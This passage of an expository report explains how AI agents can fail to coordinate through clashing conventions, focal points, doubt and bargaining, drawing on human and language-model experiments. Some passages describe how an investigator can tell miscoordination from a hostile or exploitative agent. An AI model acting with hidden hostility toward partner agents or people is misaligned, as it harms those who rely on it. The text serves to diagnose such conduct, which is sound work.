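The investigator should teach the convention to the agent under suspicion and leave its partner recognisable as an outsider. If B's agent instead learns to imitate A's agents in every respect, including their handshake, a hostile agent from A will mistake it for one of its own and cooperate. The failure will then disappear even though hostility caused it. Telling the suspected agent about the convention is safer than retraining it, because retraining might change its goals as well as its knowledge. The investigator should then ask the agent to predict its partner's choice. If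 it predicts correctly and still books another slot, ignorance of the convention is not the cause. If it predicts wrongly, it may not have learned the convention.

### Cross-play between language models

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) came close to running this test in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. In one of their games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to say which it is. A right answer earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. If they had agreed on a code for the light, using it would earn them 10. Without a code, Alice should remove the wall, which guarantees them 5 after the deduction.

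In one failed game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, found no inherent reason to prefer either code and chose "on" for cat. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, as Bob, interpreted "on" as naturally meaning dog. Average scores between different models fell well below 5. The researchers then added a short instruction telling every agent to avoid any signal that depends on an arbitrary convention. After that, the models consistently removed the wall and earned their 5 points. The payoffs had not changed, and a hostile agent could still have hurt its partner, so hostility is an unlikely cause of the earlier failures. However, the instruction did not teach either model the other's code. A stricter test would be to tell GPT-5.2 that its partner uses "on" for cat and see whether the score rose to 10.

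Incompatible conventions explained only part of the failure. When Hayler and colleagues told models that they were playing with an identical copy, GPT-5.2 in Alice's role almost stopped removing the wall and switched the light on for both animals, so Bob could learn nothing from the light. Failing this way in self-play is a capability failure. Greater capability did not reliably help. The small Qwen3-14B usually removed the wall, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

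The coordination gap between mixed teams and teams of identical models can be small when agents have longer to work together. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) compares six mixed teams of three models with teams of three copies of one model. Every mixed team scored lower on coordination than the average of its members' same-model teams, by a mean of 3.3 percentage points. Most mixed teams did better on the basic tasks, so a general lack of skill is unlikely to explain the drop. Different conventions or different planning horizons could explain it.

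### How populations of models acquire conventions

A population of models can develop a convention that nobody designed. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of one model play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from the same ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered only its last five interactions, and the instructions never mentioned a wider population. The researchers tested three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2023 or 2024. Every population settled on one name, and all except those of the oldest model, Llama-2, did so by the fifteenth round.

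The winning name varied from run to run, although each model favoured some names over others. Two populations of the same model can therefore end up with different conventions. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) found that the winner can also depend on which agents can interact. They simulated up to 100,000 agents choosing between two words, using response probabilities taken from four models. Of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, 40 usually settled on the same word whatever the network. But when GPT-4o agents chose between "she" and "he", "she" won every run among 100,000 agents who could all interact, and "he" won every run when each agent had only four neighbours.

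Not all of this agreement comes from interaction. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the naming game on 12 smaller open-weight models, of which ten formed conventions. Six of these had formed one by 50 interactions, the earliest point the measure could detect. Five of the six had full records, and in those the agents matched from the first interaction, always on the first name in the list. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent the list in a different order, the same five still agreed on one name but took 75 to 129 interactions, which suggests that they shared a preference for the name itself and needed some negotiation to settle on it. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, so list order cannot explain their result. Critics have also suggested that models merely reproduce naming experiments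 from their training data, but Bin Tareaf found that a model's ability to recognise an experiment did not predict its behaviour.

Agents that have settled on different names may struggle to coordinate even if both are willing to adapt. In a two-name version of the game, Flint Ashery and colleagues found that after a single failure, a Llama 3.1 agent nearly always switched to the name its partner had just used. If the same two agents met again immediately, both would usually switch, and by those figures they would mismatch again about 95 per cent of the time. Different models can also fail to agree because they adapt too little to each other. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) describes mixed populations containing Yi models in which the different families met often but still failed to agree, because adoption of the other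 side's name was weak. An investigator who saw only the repeated mismatches could easily mistake this slow adaptation for a refusal to cooperate.

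## Salience and focal points

Two agents that meet only once cannot develop a convention together, and they may not already share one. People often coordinate anyway. In informal tests described in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people in Connecticut to imagine that they had to meet a stranger in New York City but could not agree on a place or time beforehand. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. When 42 people tried to match a partner by naming heads or tails, 36 said heads.

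Schelling called solutions like these focal points, because they stand out to all the players for reasons other than their payoffs. Noon is no better for a meeting than 11.40, but each person can expect the other to think of it, and to expect the same of them. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, call these label-based focal points and also recognise payoff-based ones, such as an equal split of money or the lever worth 0.9 in Hu and colleagues' example. Experiments with labels are easier to interpret, because hardly anyone likes the word "heads" more than "tails", whereas people may choose an equal split out of a liking for equality.

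Schelling thought focal points could also settle disputes between opponents. Two commanders who would rather not fight may both halt at a river without communicating. The river may leave one of them with less land than a line a mile further on, but if that commander expects the other to defend the river, stopping there is still better than fighting.

### How often people match

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, asked 88 people to answer questions such as "name a flower" and another 90 to try to give the same answer as an unseen partner. Roses were the most common flower in both groups, named by 35 per cent of the first group and 67 per cent of the second. When asked for a day of the year, 6 per cent of the first group and 44 per cent of the second named 25 December. Blue narrowly beat red as the most common colour in the first group, but 59 per cent of the second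 group said red.

Economists summarise such answers with the coordination index, which is the chance that two players drawn at random chose alike. If n players answer and nⱼ of them choose option j, the index is

CI = Σⱼ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / n(n − 1)

Suppose ten players split 6, 3 and 1 over three options. The index is (30 + 6 + 0)/90 = 0.40. Multiplying it by the number of options gives a normalised index of 1.2. Players who choose at random score about 1 on average, and players who all agree score 3, the number of options.

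A high index does not prove that anyone was trying to match. If nearly everyone prefers coffee to tea, two customers will usually order the same drink without considering each other's choice. If people are trying to match, the index should rise when they have a reason to do so, as it did for flowers and dates.

### Two accounts of how people do it

One explanation is that people reason in steps about what others will do. In level-k models, a level-0 player chooses without considering anyone else, perhaps by naming a favourite. A level-1 player assumes its partner is at level 0 and chooses the best reply, a level-2 player assumes its partner is at level 1, and so on. Cognitive hierarchy theory is similar, but each player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. In a matching game, a level-1 player names whatever it thinks most people would pick for themselves, and players at higher levels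 name the same thing.

According to the rival account, team reasoning, each player asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what my partner will do?" Players look for the rule that would work best if both followed it, then do their part. That rule may select an option that neither would pick alone. Suppose the options are to win champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. A level-1 player who thinks most people want money will choose money. A team reasoner might choose "nothing", because it is the only option that is not a prize.

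The switch from blue to red seems to favour team reasoning, since level-1 players who knew the favourite colour would have said blue. But they might have wrongly thought the favourite was red. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues addressed this problem in *Explaining Focal Points* (2010), with experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They gave people lists of options and asked each person to do one of three things: pick an option, guess another participant's choice, or coordinate with a partner by choosing the same option. People's choices when coordinating should resemble the guesses if they reason in steps, but can differ from them if they reason as a team.

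Results differed between the two cities. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026), which reused the questions, reports the average normalised index for each instruction. In Amsterdam it was 1.12 for picking, 1.27 for guessing and 1.85 for coordinating. People there agreed far more when they tried to match than when they guessed, and they moved towards the option that lacked a feature all the others had, which fits team reasoning. In Nottingham the figures were 1.20, 1.98 and 2.18, so guesses agreed almost as well as coordinating choices. That fits cognitive hierarchy theory better, and Bardsley and colleagues concluded that people's reasoning depends on the context. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) later found, in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, that people were readier to reason as a team when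 the best outcome for the pair also gave more equal payoffs than the alternatives.

The three instructions are useful whichever account is right, because they separate what an agent prefers from what it does to match. The previous section's test compared an agent's prediction with its booking, and the "pick" instruction also shows what the agent would choose freely. Suppose the bakery's agent picks Tuesday, guesses that the café's agent will take Wednesday, and still books Tuesday when told to match. It may be insisting on its own day, or it may expect the café's agent to switch to Tuesday. An agent that picks Wednesday but books Tuesday to match has put agreement ahead of its own preference.

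### Ten cents' difference

*The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tested whether an obvious label still helps players coordinate when their interests differ slightly. Two players each chose between options labelled X and Y, and earned money only if they chose the same one. According to the 2020 review by Isoni and colleagues, 76 per cent of players chose X when every payoff was $5. Two randomly paired players would match with probability 0.76² + 0.24² = 0.64. The experimenters then changed the payoffs so that one player earned slightly more from matching on X and the other from matching on Y.

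| Payoffs from a match | Share choosing X | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

Giving one player an extra ten cents pushed the matching rate well below the 50 per cent expected from two coin tosses. The label was as visible as before, and both players still had far more to gain from matching at all than from matching on the option they preferred. A later experiment by Parravano and Poulsen, which also tested stakes a tenth as large and three times as large, broadly confirmed the pattern.

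Level-k reasoning offers one explanation. The survey *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* applies it to Battle of the Sexes, the game introduced earlier as Bach or Stravinsky. If level-0 players choose at random, a level-1 player does best to insist on its favourite. A level-2 player expects its partner to insist, so it gives way. A level-3 player expects its partner to give way, so it insists, and higher levels keep alternating. Two players match only if exactly one of them insists. If a share v of players insist, the chance of a match is 2v(1 − v), which is at most one half.

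The formula shows that pairs in the table failed for different reasons. In the ten-cent game, a matching rate of 38 per cent means that either roughly a quarter or roughly three quarters of the players insisted. The players who stood to gain from X were less likely to choose it, so the share was a quarter. Most players therefore chose the option that paid their partner more, and pairs failed largely because both gave way. In the games with $6 and $10, most players on both sides chose the option that paid them more. By the formula, a little over 60 per cent of them insisted.

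The failures became much rarer when the experimenters made the payoffs equal, so the payoff difference did cause the extra failures. But most players in the ten-cent game did not pursue the extra money, so a clash of interests does not explain all the failures. An investigator could easily miss this, because the players wanted different outcomes and chose differently. The investigator needs to check whether each side chose its own favourite or the other's. Even players who chose their own may not have been trying to make their partner give way, since a level-1 player chooses its favourite only because it thinks its partner is choosing at random.

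### Cues in bargaining

Some cues help players coordinate despite a conflict of interest better than the letters X and Y did. *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013) framed each player's choice as a claim to some of a set of valuable objects. Players also saw cues that linked particular objects to each player but had no effect on the payoffs. These cues worked as powerful focal points and increased the players' joint earnings. The framing may explain why they worked better than X and Y, since it is natural to divide objects on a table by each taking the nearest ones, while a letter gives players no rule for who should have what.

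Cues attached to the players can also serve as focal points. The 2020 review by Isoni and colleagues describes a version of Bach or Stravinsky, run by Cooper and colleagues in 1993, in which each player's favourite outcome gave that player 600 points and the other player 200. Pairs reached the first player's favourite in 19 per cent of games when both chose at once, and in 62 per cent when the first player moved first, although the second player did not learn what the first had done. Knowing who went first was enough to suggest which player should give way.

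Some such cues help only some pairs. Holm found in 2000 that Swedish men and women both insisted on their own favourite more often when they knew their partner was a woman. This helped mixed pairs, because the man tended to insist and the woman to give way, but it made two women more likely to clash. An observer might mistake their clash for stubbornness, when each woman may have been following a cue that the other would yield. Attitudes to women could also explain the behaviour, since Holm used the participants' real gender.

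Two cues can also point to different divisions. In an experiment that Mehta and colleagues ran in 1992, also described in the 2020 review, two players held four aces between them, worth £10 as a set, and each named the share it wanted. They got nothing if their demands added up to more than £10. When each held two aces, 95 per cent of players demanded £5. When the aces were split three to one, the cards suggested £7.50 and £2.50, but an equal split was still an obvious solution. About half the players with one ace demanded £5, while 36 per cent of those with three demanded either £6 or £7.50. These demands alone would leave about one pair in six with nothing. (Disputes of this kind can also come from differing ideas of fairness, as a later section explains.)

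The cues did not always overcome the conflict. In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019), players knew only their own payoffs. This information could not help them coordinate, so they would have done better to ignore it and follow the cue. They used it anyway, and the cues improved coordination only slightly. *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (Isoni and Sugden, 2025) found that people were more likely to claim nearby discs than distant ones, but that players whom the layout favoured sometimes declined the advantage. In another disc experiment, summarised by the American Economic Association, players had 90 seconds to agree. In one lopsided layout, the favoured side earned 10 per cent more than the other over 72 matches. Yet in many pairs, both players claimed the most valuable disc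 until one backed down just before time ran out. These players could see each other's claims, so they were playing Chicken, and failing to notice the cue would not explain their behaviour.

### What stands out to language models

Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 language models on the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions, 14 from each city. Their main analysis covers seven open-weight Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss models from 2024 and 2025. Each model answered each question 90 times, under three random orderings of the options. The table gives the average normalised index for people and for two of the model families, pooling the answers of each family's larger models.

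| | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam, pick** | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| **Amsterdam, guess** | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| **Amsterdam, coordinate** | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| **Nottingham, pick** | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| **Nottingham, guess** | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| **Nottingham, coordinate** | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models agreed with their own family at least roughly as well as people agreed with one another, even when not asked to match. Telling people to coordinate instead of pick raised their index by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, while the same change raised the Llama and Qwen figures by only 0.15 to 0.29. Most of the models' agreement therefore seems to come from shared tendencies rather than from trying to match.

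When Aharon and colleagues pooled all seven models, the results remained competitive with people's on the Amsterdam questions but were clearly worse than people's at guessing and coordinating on the Nottingham questions. They say that people also did better than the separate model families in Nottingham, but their own figures put Llama above people. Disagreement between families caused at least part of the pooled models' weakness in Nottingham, much as agents in the previous section succeeded in self-play but failed in cross-play.

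The Nottingham questions where models did worst relative to people show what each group found salient. People trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night from five times of the week, while the models split between two answers. Of the five prizes, people chose money and models most often chose chocolate. Given Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people favoured Florida and models tended to take whichever option came first. Taking the first option could not help them match because the order varied, but the prompt did not mention this. Some models reasoned that another language model would probably take the first option too. When the options were the year 2000 and four years around 1980, many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number.

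More reasoning did not clearly improve coordination. Aharon and colleagues ran GPT-oss at low, medium and high reasoning settings, and agreement sometimes fell as reasoning increased. The larger model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option anyway. Thinking harder about a partner may not cure miscoordination, because a player can reason at length about which option stands out without learning which one stands out to the partner.

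Agreement among the models rose when a short prompt about culture told each model that it and its human partner were both from Nottingham, or both from Amsterdam, and asked it to choose accordingly. With this prompt, the models agreed as much as or more than people did in both cities. For the times of the week, almost all the models chose Saturday night, and their index reached 4.74 out of a possible 5. The prompt did not help with Florida, and it sometimes led a model to a worse choice. When asked to choose a year, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978, when Nottingham Forest won the football league, although 2000 would have been the more natural choice for most people.

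It is unclear how much of the gain came from thinking about culture, because the new prompt also changed the partner from another language model to a human from a particular city. A model that ignored Florida under the ordinary prompt may have had no reason to consider what people would choose. Two other prompts, one recommending the odd one out and the other listing several ways an option can stand out, had little effect overall. But on the question about places, the odd-one-out prompt made the models choose Ontario, the only Canadian option, almost every time.

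Aharon and colleagues also tested bargaining with a game called the Bargaining Table. Two players each have a square on a board, with discs of different values scattered around them. Without talking, each player assigns every disc to one player or the other. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20 per cent of it. In the first game, five discs were worth 12 points in total. Assigning each disc to the nearer player would have given both players 6 points, but if both had claimed every disc, each would have lost 2.4 points. Any division the players agree on is an equilibrium, so the game had 32 equilibria, and distance offered an obvious way to choose among them.

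Across all the games, pairs of people earned a combined 51.5 points on average. A language model and a person together earned about 61, close to the 66 from one of the pairings that included a fixed strategy of assigning each disc to the nearer player. Two players who claimed everything would have lost a combined 41.6. Telling GPT-oss-120B to maximise its own payoff barely changed the result, so the model apparently predicted little gain from claiming more. As in the matching questions, more reasoning did not improve payoffs, but a larger model did better. With ordinary prompts, the person earned an average of 18.8 against GPT-oss-20B and 32.0 against GPT-oss-120B, while each model earned about 28.5. Someone who saw only the smaller model's games might suspect it of exploiting its partner, but the payoffs alone cannot show whether it was greedier or just worse at predicting which division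 the person would expect.

In a further test, models used maps of 65 real incidents to predict where missing hikers had been found. The best prompt about landmarks and human movement reduced the average error by only 11 metres across all 65. In the 36 cases where GPT-5.5 judged that the hiker had ended up at a salient place, the same prompt reduced it by 170 metres, from 2,580 to 2,410. A rescuer could not have picked out these cases in advance, because GPT-5.5 made the judgement after seeing where the hiker was found.

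### When different things stand out

A focal point works only if it stands out to both players. If people favoured Florida and models favoured Ontario, each group would coordinate well internally, but mixed pairs would usually fail, like the agents with opposite conventions in the previous section.

Aharon and colleagues measured something close to this by mixing people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B. On the Nottingham "coordinate" questions, the mixture lowered the normalised index by 0.87, from about 2.18 for people alone to about 1.31. If half the answers came from each side, half of all random pairs would contain a person and a model, a quarter would contain two people, and a quarter two copies of the model. So

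1.31 = ¼ × 2.18 + ¼ × G + ½ × X

where G is the model's index with itself and X is the index for a person paired with a model. G should be at least about 1, the score for random choice, so X can be at most about 1.03. A person and the model therefore matched no more often than two players choosing at random, and probably less often. The model did not know that its answers would be compared with a person's, which makes the result a better measure of how much its habits differ from people's than of how well it can adapt to them. With the prompt about culture, which did mention a human partner, mixing still lowered the index by 0.49 in Nottingham, but by only 0.09 in Amsterdam.

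Two models can diverge in the same way, as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 did over the meaning of the light. Such failures are miscoordination, but the players can find them hard to recognise. To a person who thinks Florida is the obvious answer, a partner that keeps choosing Ontario looks obstinate, and the partner has equal reason to think the same of the person. One remedy is a cue that both sides will notice and interpret alike. For example, the mill could mark Tuesday as the standard delivery day and tell both purchasing agents to use it unless they have agreed otherwise. That will probably be enough if neither firm cares about the day, but the results from the ten-cent game suggest that a label alone may not be enough if Wednesday saves the café even a few pence.

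## Choosing the safe action out of doubt about the other side

With a standard delivery day, both purchasing agents know which slot to book, but neither can be sure the other will book it. An agent may still order from the wholesaler to be safe if booking alone would leave its firm without flour.

Suppose two agents are playing a Stag Hunt. If both hunt stag, each gets 4 points. An agent that hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and an agent that hunts stag alone gets 0.

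| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A player who thinks its partner will hunt stag with probability p expects 4p from hunting stag and 3 from taking a hare, so it should hunt stag only if p is at least 0.75. If two players both want the stag but each is only 70 per cent confident that the other will hunt it, both will take hares, because each expects 2.8 from hunting stag and 3 from taking a hare.

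Learning more about each other may make players less likely to cooperate. If one player found out that its partner was only 70 per cent confident, it could work out that the partner would take a hare, and its own confidence should fall to zero. Each player needs to trust its partner and believe that the partner trusts it. *Cooperation and Shared Beliefs about Trust in the Assurance Game* (Jansson and Eriksson, 2015) tested this on 234 students in Stockholm, who answered a questionnaire about how far they trusted people and then played Stag Hunts with one another. Although the payoffs were the same, the students hunted stag 58 per cent of the time when they learned that their partner had scored high on trust, and 31 per cent when the partner had scored low.

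### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In 1988, the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten described two ways of choosing between equilibria. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does, as hunting stag together does here. In a symmetric game with two actions, an equilibrium is risk dominant if its action is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to take either action. Against such a partner, hunting stag yields 2 on average and taking hares yields 3, so the equilibrium in which both take hares is risk dominant.

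Risk dominance is yes or no, but hunting stag can be more or less risky. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) measures this risk by stag's basin of attraction, the maximum probability with which the partner can take a hare while stag remains a best reply. Stag is risk dominant when its basin is larger than 50 per cent, and in the game above the basin is 25 per cent.

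Dal Bó and colleagues pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 participants. In games with the same proportions as the one above, 60 per cent of people hunted stag in the first round and 56 per cent in the eighth. By the eighth round, though, everyone was hunting stag in some sessions and nobody was in others. Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance reliably predicted what people did, although they hunted stag more often when stag's basin was larger.

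Participants probably chose hare because they doubted their partners, not because they disliked risk. In a new experiment, Dal Bó and colleagues paid some participants in chances of winning a fixed prize of $35 instead of in money. Someone who wants the prize should maximise the chance of winning it, however they feel about risk, yet these participants chose much as the others did.

Language models also behave roughly as if they had a confidence threshold. In the group Stag Hunts in *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026), rules for hunting stag only when enough other agents had reported doing so matched 83 to 85 per cent of the models' choices.

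### The weakest-link experiments

Doubt does more damage in a large group if one person can spoil the result for everyone. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied a game of this kind, and Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, gives a full account of what happened. Each player chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. The pay for a round, in dollars, was

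0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

If everyone chose 7, each player earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Any level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, because going higher wastes effort and going lower reduces the minimum.

The players were students at Texas A&M University, in groups of 14 to 16, who normally learned only the group's lowest choice after each round. Their choices varied widely in the first round and then fell. Some groups went on to play rounds in which effort cost nothing, rounds in which the cost was restored, and rounds in pairs.

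| Condition | Players | Cost per unit of effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original game** | 14–16 | 10 cents | 72% reached the lowest effort within ten rounds |
| **Free effort** | 14–16 | None | 84% chose the highest effort at once, and 96% by round five |
| **Cost restored** | 14–16 | 10 cents | 84% reached the lowest effort within five rounds |
| **Fixed pairs** | 2 | 10 cents | 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds |
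| **Changing pairs** | 2 | 10 cents | No clear trend |

The larger the group, the more confident a player must be in each partner to risk choosing 7. Suppose everyone chooses either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is worthwhile if the chance that all the others choose 7 is at least one half, since 0.5 × $1.30 + 0.5 × $0.10 = $0.70, which is what choosing 1 pays for certain. A player with one partner therefore needs to be 50 per cent confident in that partner. A player with 15 partners who choose independently needs to be about 95.5 per cent confident in each, because 0.955^15 is about one half. Someone who is 90 per cent confident in each partner should choose 7 in a pair and 1 in a group of 16.

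This calculation may also explain why the groups' choices fell again when the cost returned. The players had just seen that nearly everyone would choose 7 when effort was free, but even 96 per cent is barely above the threshold for a group of 16.

Players who changed partners every round showed no steady improvement, so playing in pairs was not enough by itself. A player with a fixed partner can choose high effort at a loss for a round or two to encourage the partner to follow, but there is much less reason to do this when the two will never meet again.

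### What restores coordination

Later experimenters found many ways to prevent the slide. Devetag and Ortmann (2006) reviewed this work in *When and Why?* and concluded that such failures are probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it.

Some remedies reduce how much players lose when others don't match their effort. Players do better when effort costs less, when the safe option is less attractive, or when they play more rounds for smaller stakes, which gives them room to experiment. Other remedies raise players' confidence in each other. In one experiment by Weber, groups started small, built a record of high effort, and then slowly added new members who knew that record. Communication often helps too, as a later section explains.

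People can be more willing to take a risk when they expect to meet the same partner again. Devetag and Ortmann describe an experiment by Clark and Sefton in which 60 per cent of players with a fixed partner took the risky action in the first round, compared with 30 per cent of players who would change partners. Nobody had yet seen anyone else's choice, so experience cannot explain the difference.

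Practice across different games can also help. Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio had groups of eight people play 75 Stag Hunts in pairs, with a new payoff for the safe choice, hare, each time. When that payoff was high enough to make hare risk dominant, people still hunted stag 65 per cent of the time in the first ten rounds and about 90 per cent in the last ten.

Devetag and Ortmann argue that these remedies make experiments more like ordinary life, where people talk, watch each other and meet repeatedly. Their argument is fair for colleagues or regular suppliers, but weaker for two purchasing agents that meet once and cannot exchange messages, because their situation is closer to that of the students in the original game.

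### How to tell doubt from unwillingness

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player scores more by defecting, however confident they are that the partner will cooperate. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger et al., 2021) used a version in which players got 70 points each for mutual cooperation and 30 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 100 and its partner got nothing. Defecting therefore earned 30 points more whatever the partner did. In the paper's Stag Hunt, players got 100 points each for mutual cooperation, 50 for the safe action and nothing for cooperating alone, so cooperation was worthwhile for anyone more than 50 per cent confident that the partner would cooperate.

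Karpus and colleagues also asked people to predict what their partner would do. Few of those who expected cooperation refused to cooperate in the Stag Hunt, but many did in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Among those who expected a human partner to cooperate, 98 per cent cooperated in the Stag Hunt and 71 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With an AI agent as partner, the figures were 91 and 54 per cent.

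An investigator who copies this method should ask for a probability instead of a yes or no. If asked for a yes or no, the two hunters who were 70 per cent confident would both have predicted cooperation and then taken hares. They would have looked unwilling to cooperate, although a little more confidence would have changed their minds.

The points may also differ from what a player values. Suppose that a player in this Prisoner's Dilemma would feel guilty about exploiting a cooperative partner, and that the guilt is as bad as losing 40 points. Defecting against a cooperator is then worth 60 to that player, less than the 70 from cooperating. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 70p and defecting is worth 60p + 30(1 − p), so the player should cooperate when p is at least 0.75. With these preferences, the player is in a Stag Hunt and may defect only because they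 doubt that the partner will cooperate.

Replacing the partner with a machine that is certain to cooperate removes the doubt. A player who took hares out of caution should then start hunting stag, while a selfish player in the Prisoner's Dilemma should keep defecting. The AI agents in the experiment by Karpus and colleagues imitated human choices, so people could not be sure the agents would cooperate in the Stag Hunt. But in another game, the second player learned that the first had already cooperated, and could then choose 70 points each, or 100 for themselves and nothing for the first player. In that game, 75 per cent of people shared the points with a human first player, and 34 per cent did so with an AI agent.

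Doubt cannot explain either figure, because the first player had already moved. The difference between them shows a weakness of the test, since a machine partner can change how much a person cares about the partner as well as how much they trust it. The effect also depends on the country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) found that people in Japan cooperated with AI agents as much as with humans. This weakness matters less in the Stag Hunt, where a player gains nothing by exploiting a cooperative partner. A better comparison for the Prisoner's Dilemma would use a machine partner in both conditions and vary only whether the player knows it will cooperate.

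If people cooperate in pairs but stop cooperating in large groups with the same payoffs, doubt about the others is a likely cause, because each extra member is another person who might let the group down. But larger groups can also do worse for other reasons. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) describes a guessing game in which group members had to reach a shared target but received feedback only on the group as a whole. The game had no safe option, yet both people and language models did worse in larger groups. The models often did worse than people because they kept changing their guesses even when they were close to the target, which an investigator could easily mistake for a loss of trust.

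Suppose someone promises 3 points to any player who hunts stag alone. Hunting stag is now never worse than taking a hare, so a doubtful player should switch. A similar promise would not change a selfish player's choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If a lone cooperator received 30 points instead of nothing, cooperating would no longer be a risk, but defecting against a cooperator would still earn 100 points instead of 70. Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986) make the same distinction for group projects in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*. People may hold back because they hope to benefit from others' contributions or because they fear losing their own if the project fails, and a refund removes only the fear.

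The free-effort rounds in the weakest-link experiments come close to such a guarantee, since a player could not lose by choosing 7. The students' quick move to the highest effort is good evidence that they understood the game and were willing to cooperate. However, free effort also doubled what each player gained when everyone moved from 1 to 7, from 60 cents to $1.20, and this larger gain may account for some of the change.

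Guarantees can also be a practical remedy. Lee (2012), in *Gaining Assurances*, gives the example of deposit insurance, which protects savers if other savers' withdrawals bring down their bank. In the case of the lorry, the mill could promise flour at the wholesaler's price to any firm that books a slot alone. If both firms believed the promise and booked the same slot, the mill would never have to honour it. If an agent still ordered from the wholesaler, its choice would need some explanation other than doubt about the other firm.

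### Whether the worse equilibrium is miscoordination

Economists use "coordination failure" in two senses, as Devetag and Ortmann point out. It can mean that the players reached no equilibrium, as when two agents book different days, or that they reached an equilibrium worse than the best one available. Hunters who both take hares have failed only in the second sense.

This is arguably not miscoordination. By the last rounds of the original weakest-link game, players who expected a minimum of 1 were usually right, and choosing 1 was their best reply, so their choices were coordinated. Clifton accordingly lists inefficient equilibria separately from miscoordination.

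But those expectations were correct only because people acted on them. Crawford describes such beliefs as self-confirming, and a shared belief that everyone would choose 7 would have confirmed itself just as well. Once everyone has settled on the safe action, no one imposes a loss on the others by choosing it. A hunter who takes a hare gets 3 whatever its partner does, so it loses nothing when the partner takes a hare too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, by contrast, a player who defects against another defector reduces that player's score from 100 points to 30. Settling on the worse equilibrium is therefore best treated as miscoordination, because the players' choices fit one another but did not produce the outcome they all wanted, and nobody accepted the loss to gain something from it.

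The two hunters who were each 70 per cent confident that the other would hunt stag are a harder case. Each took a hare knowing that this would probably leave the other with nothing. They are more like the driver who accepts a 40 per cent chance of a crash than like players who no longer expect anyone to cooperate. They meant to protect themselves and not to do harm, but the same motive is much more dangerous when the safest action is to attack first.

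## Incompatible demands in bargaining

Trust would be enough for the two hunters, because both want to share the stag, but it is not enough for agents that must also agree how to divide a gain. Suppose the mill offers the bakery and the café a joint discount of £100, and each firm's purchasing agent claims a share without seeing the other's claim. Each firm gets what its agent claimed if the claims total £100 or less; otherwise, neither gets anything. The bakery's agent claims £60 because the bakery buys 60 per cent of the flour, and the café's agent claims £50 because there are two firms. Both firms lose the discount, although either agent would have settled for less.

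This is the Nash demand game, which John Nash used in a 1953 paper. Any two claims that add up to exactly £100 are an equilibrium, so in whole pounds there are 101 efficient ways to agree. The agents failed to coordinate, because each claim belongs to one of these equilibria and either agent would have lowered its claim if it had known the other's. Their interests also clashed, because every extra pound for one firm comes from the other. Claiming too little can also waste money, since nobody gets the remaining £20 if both agents claim £40.

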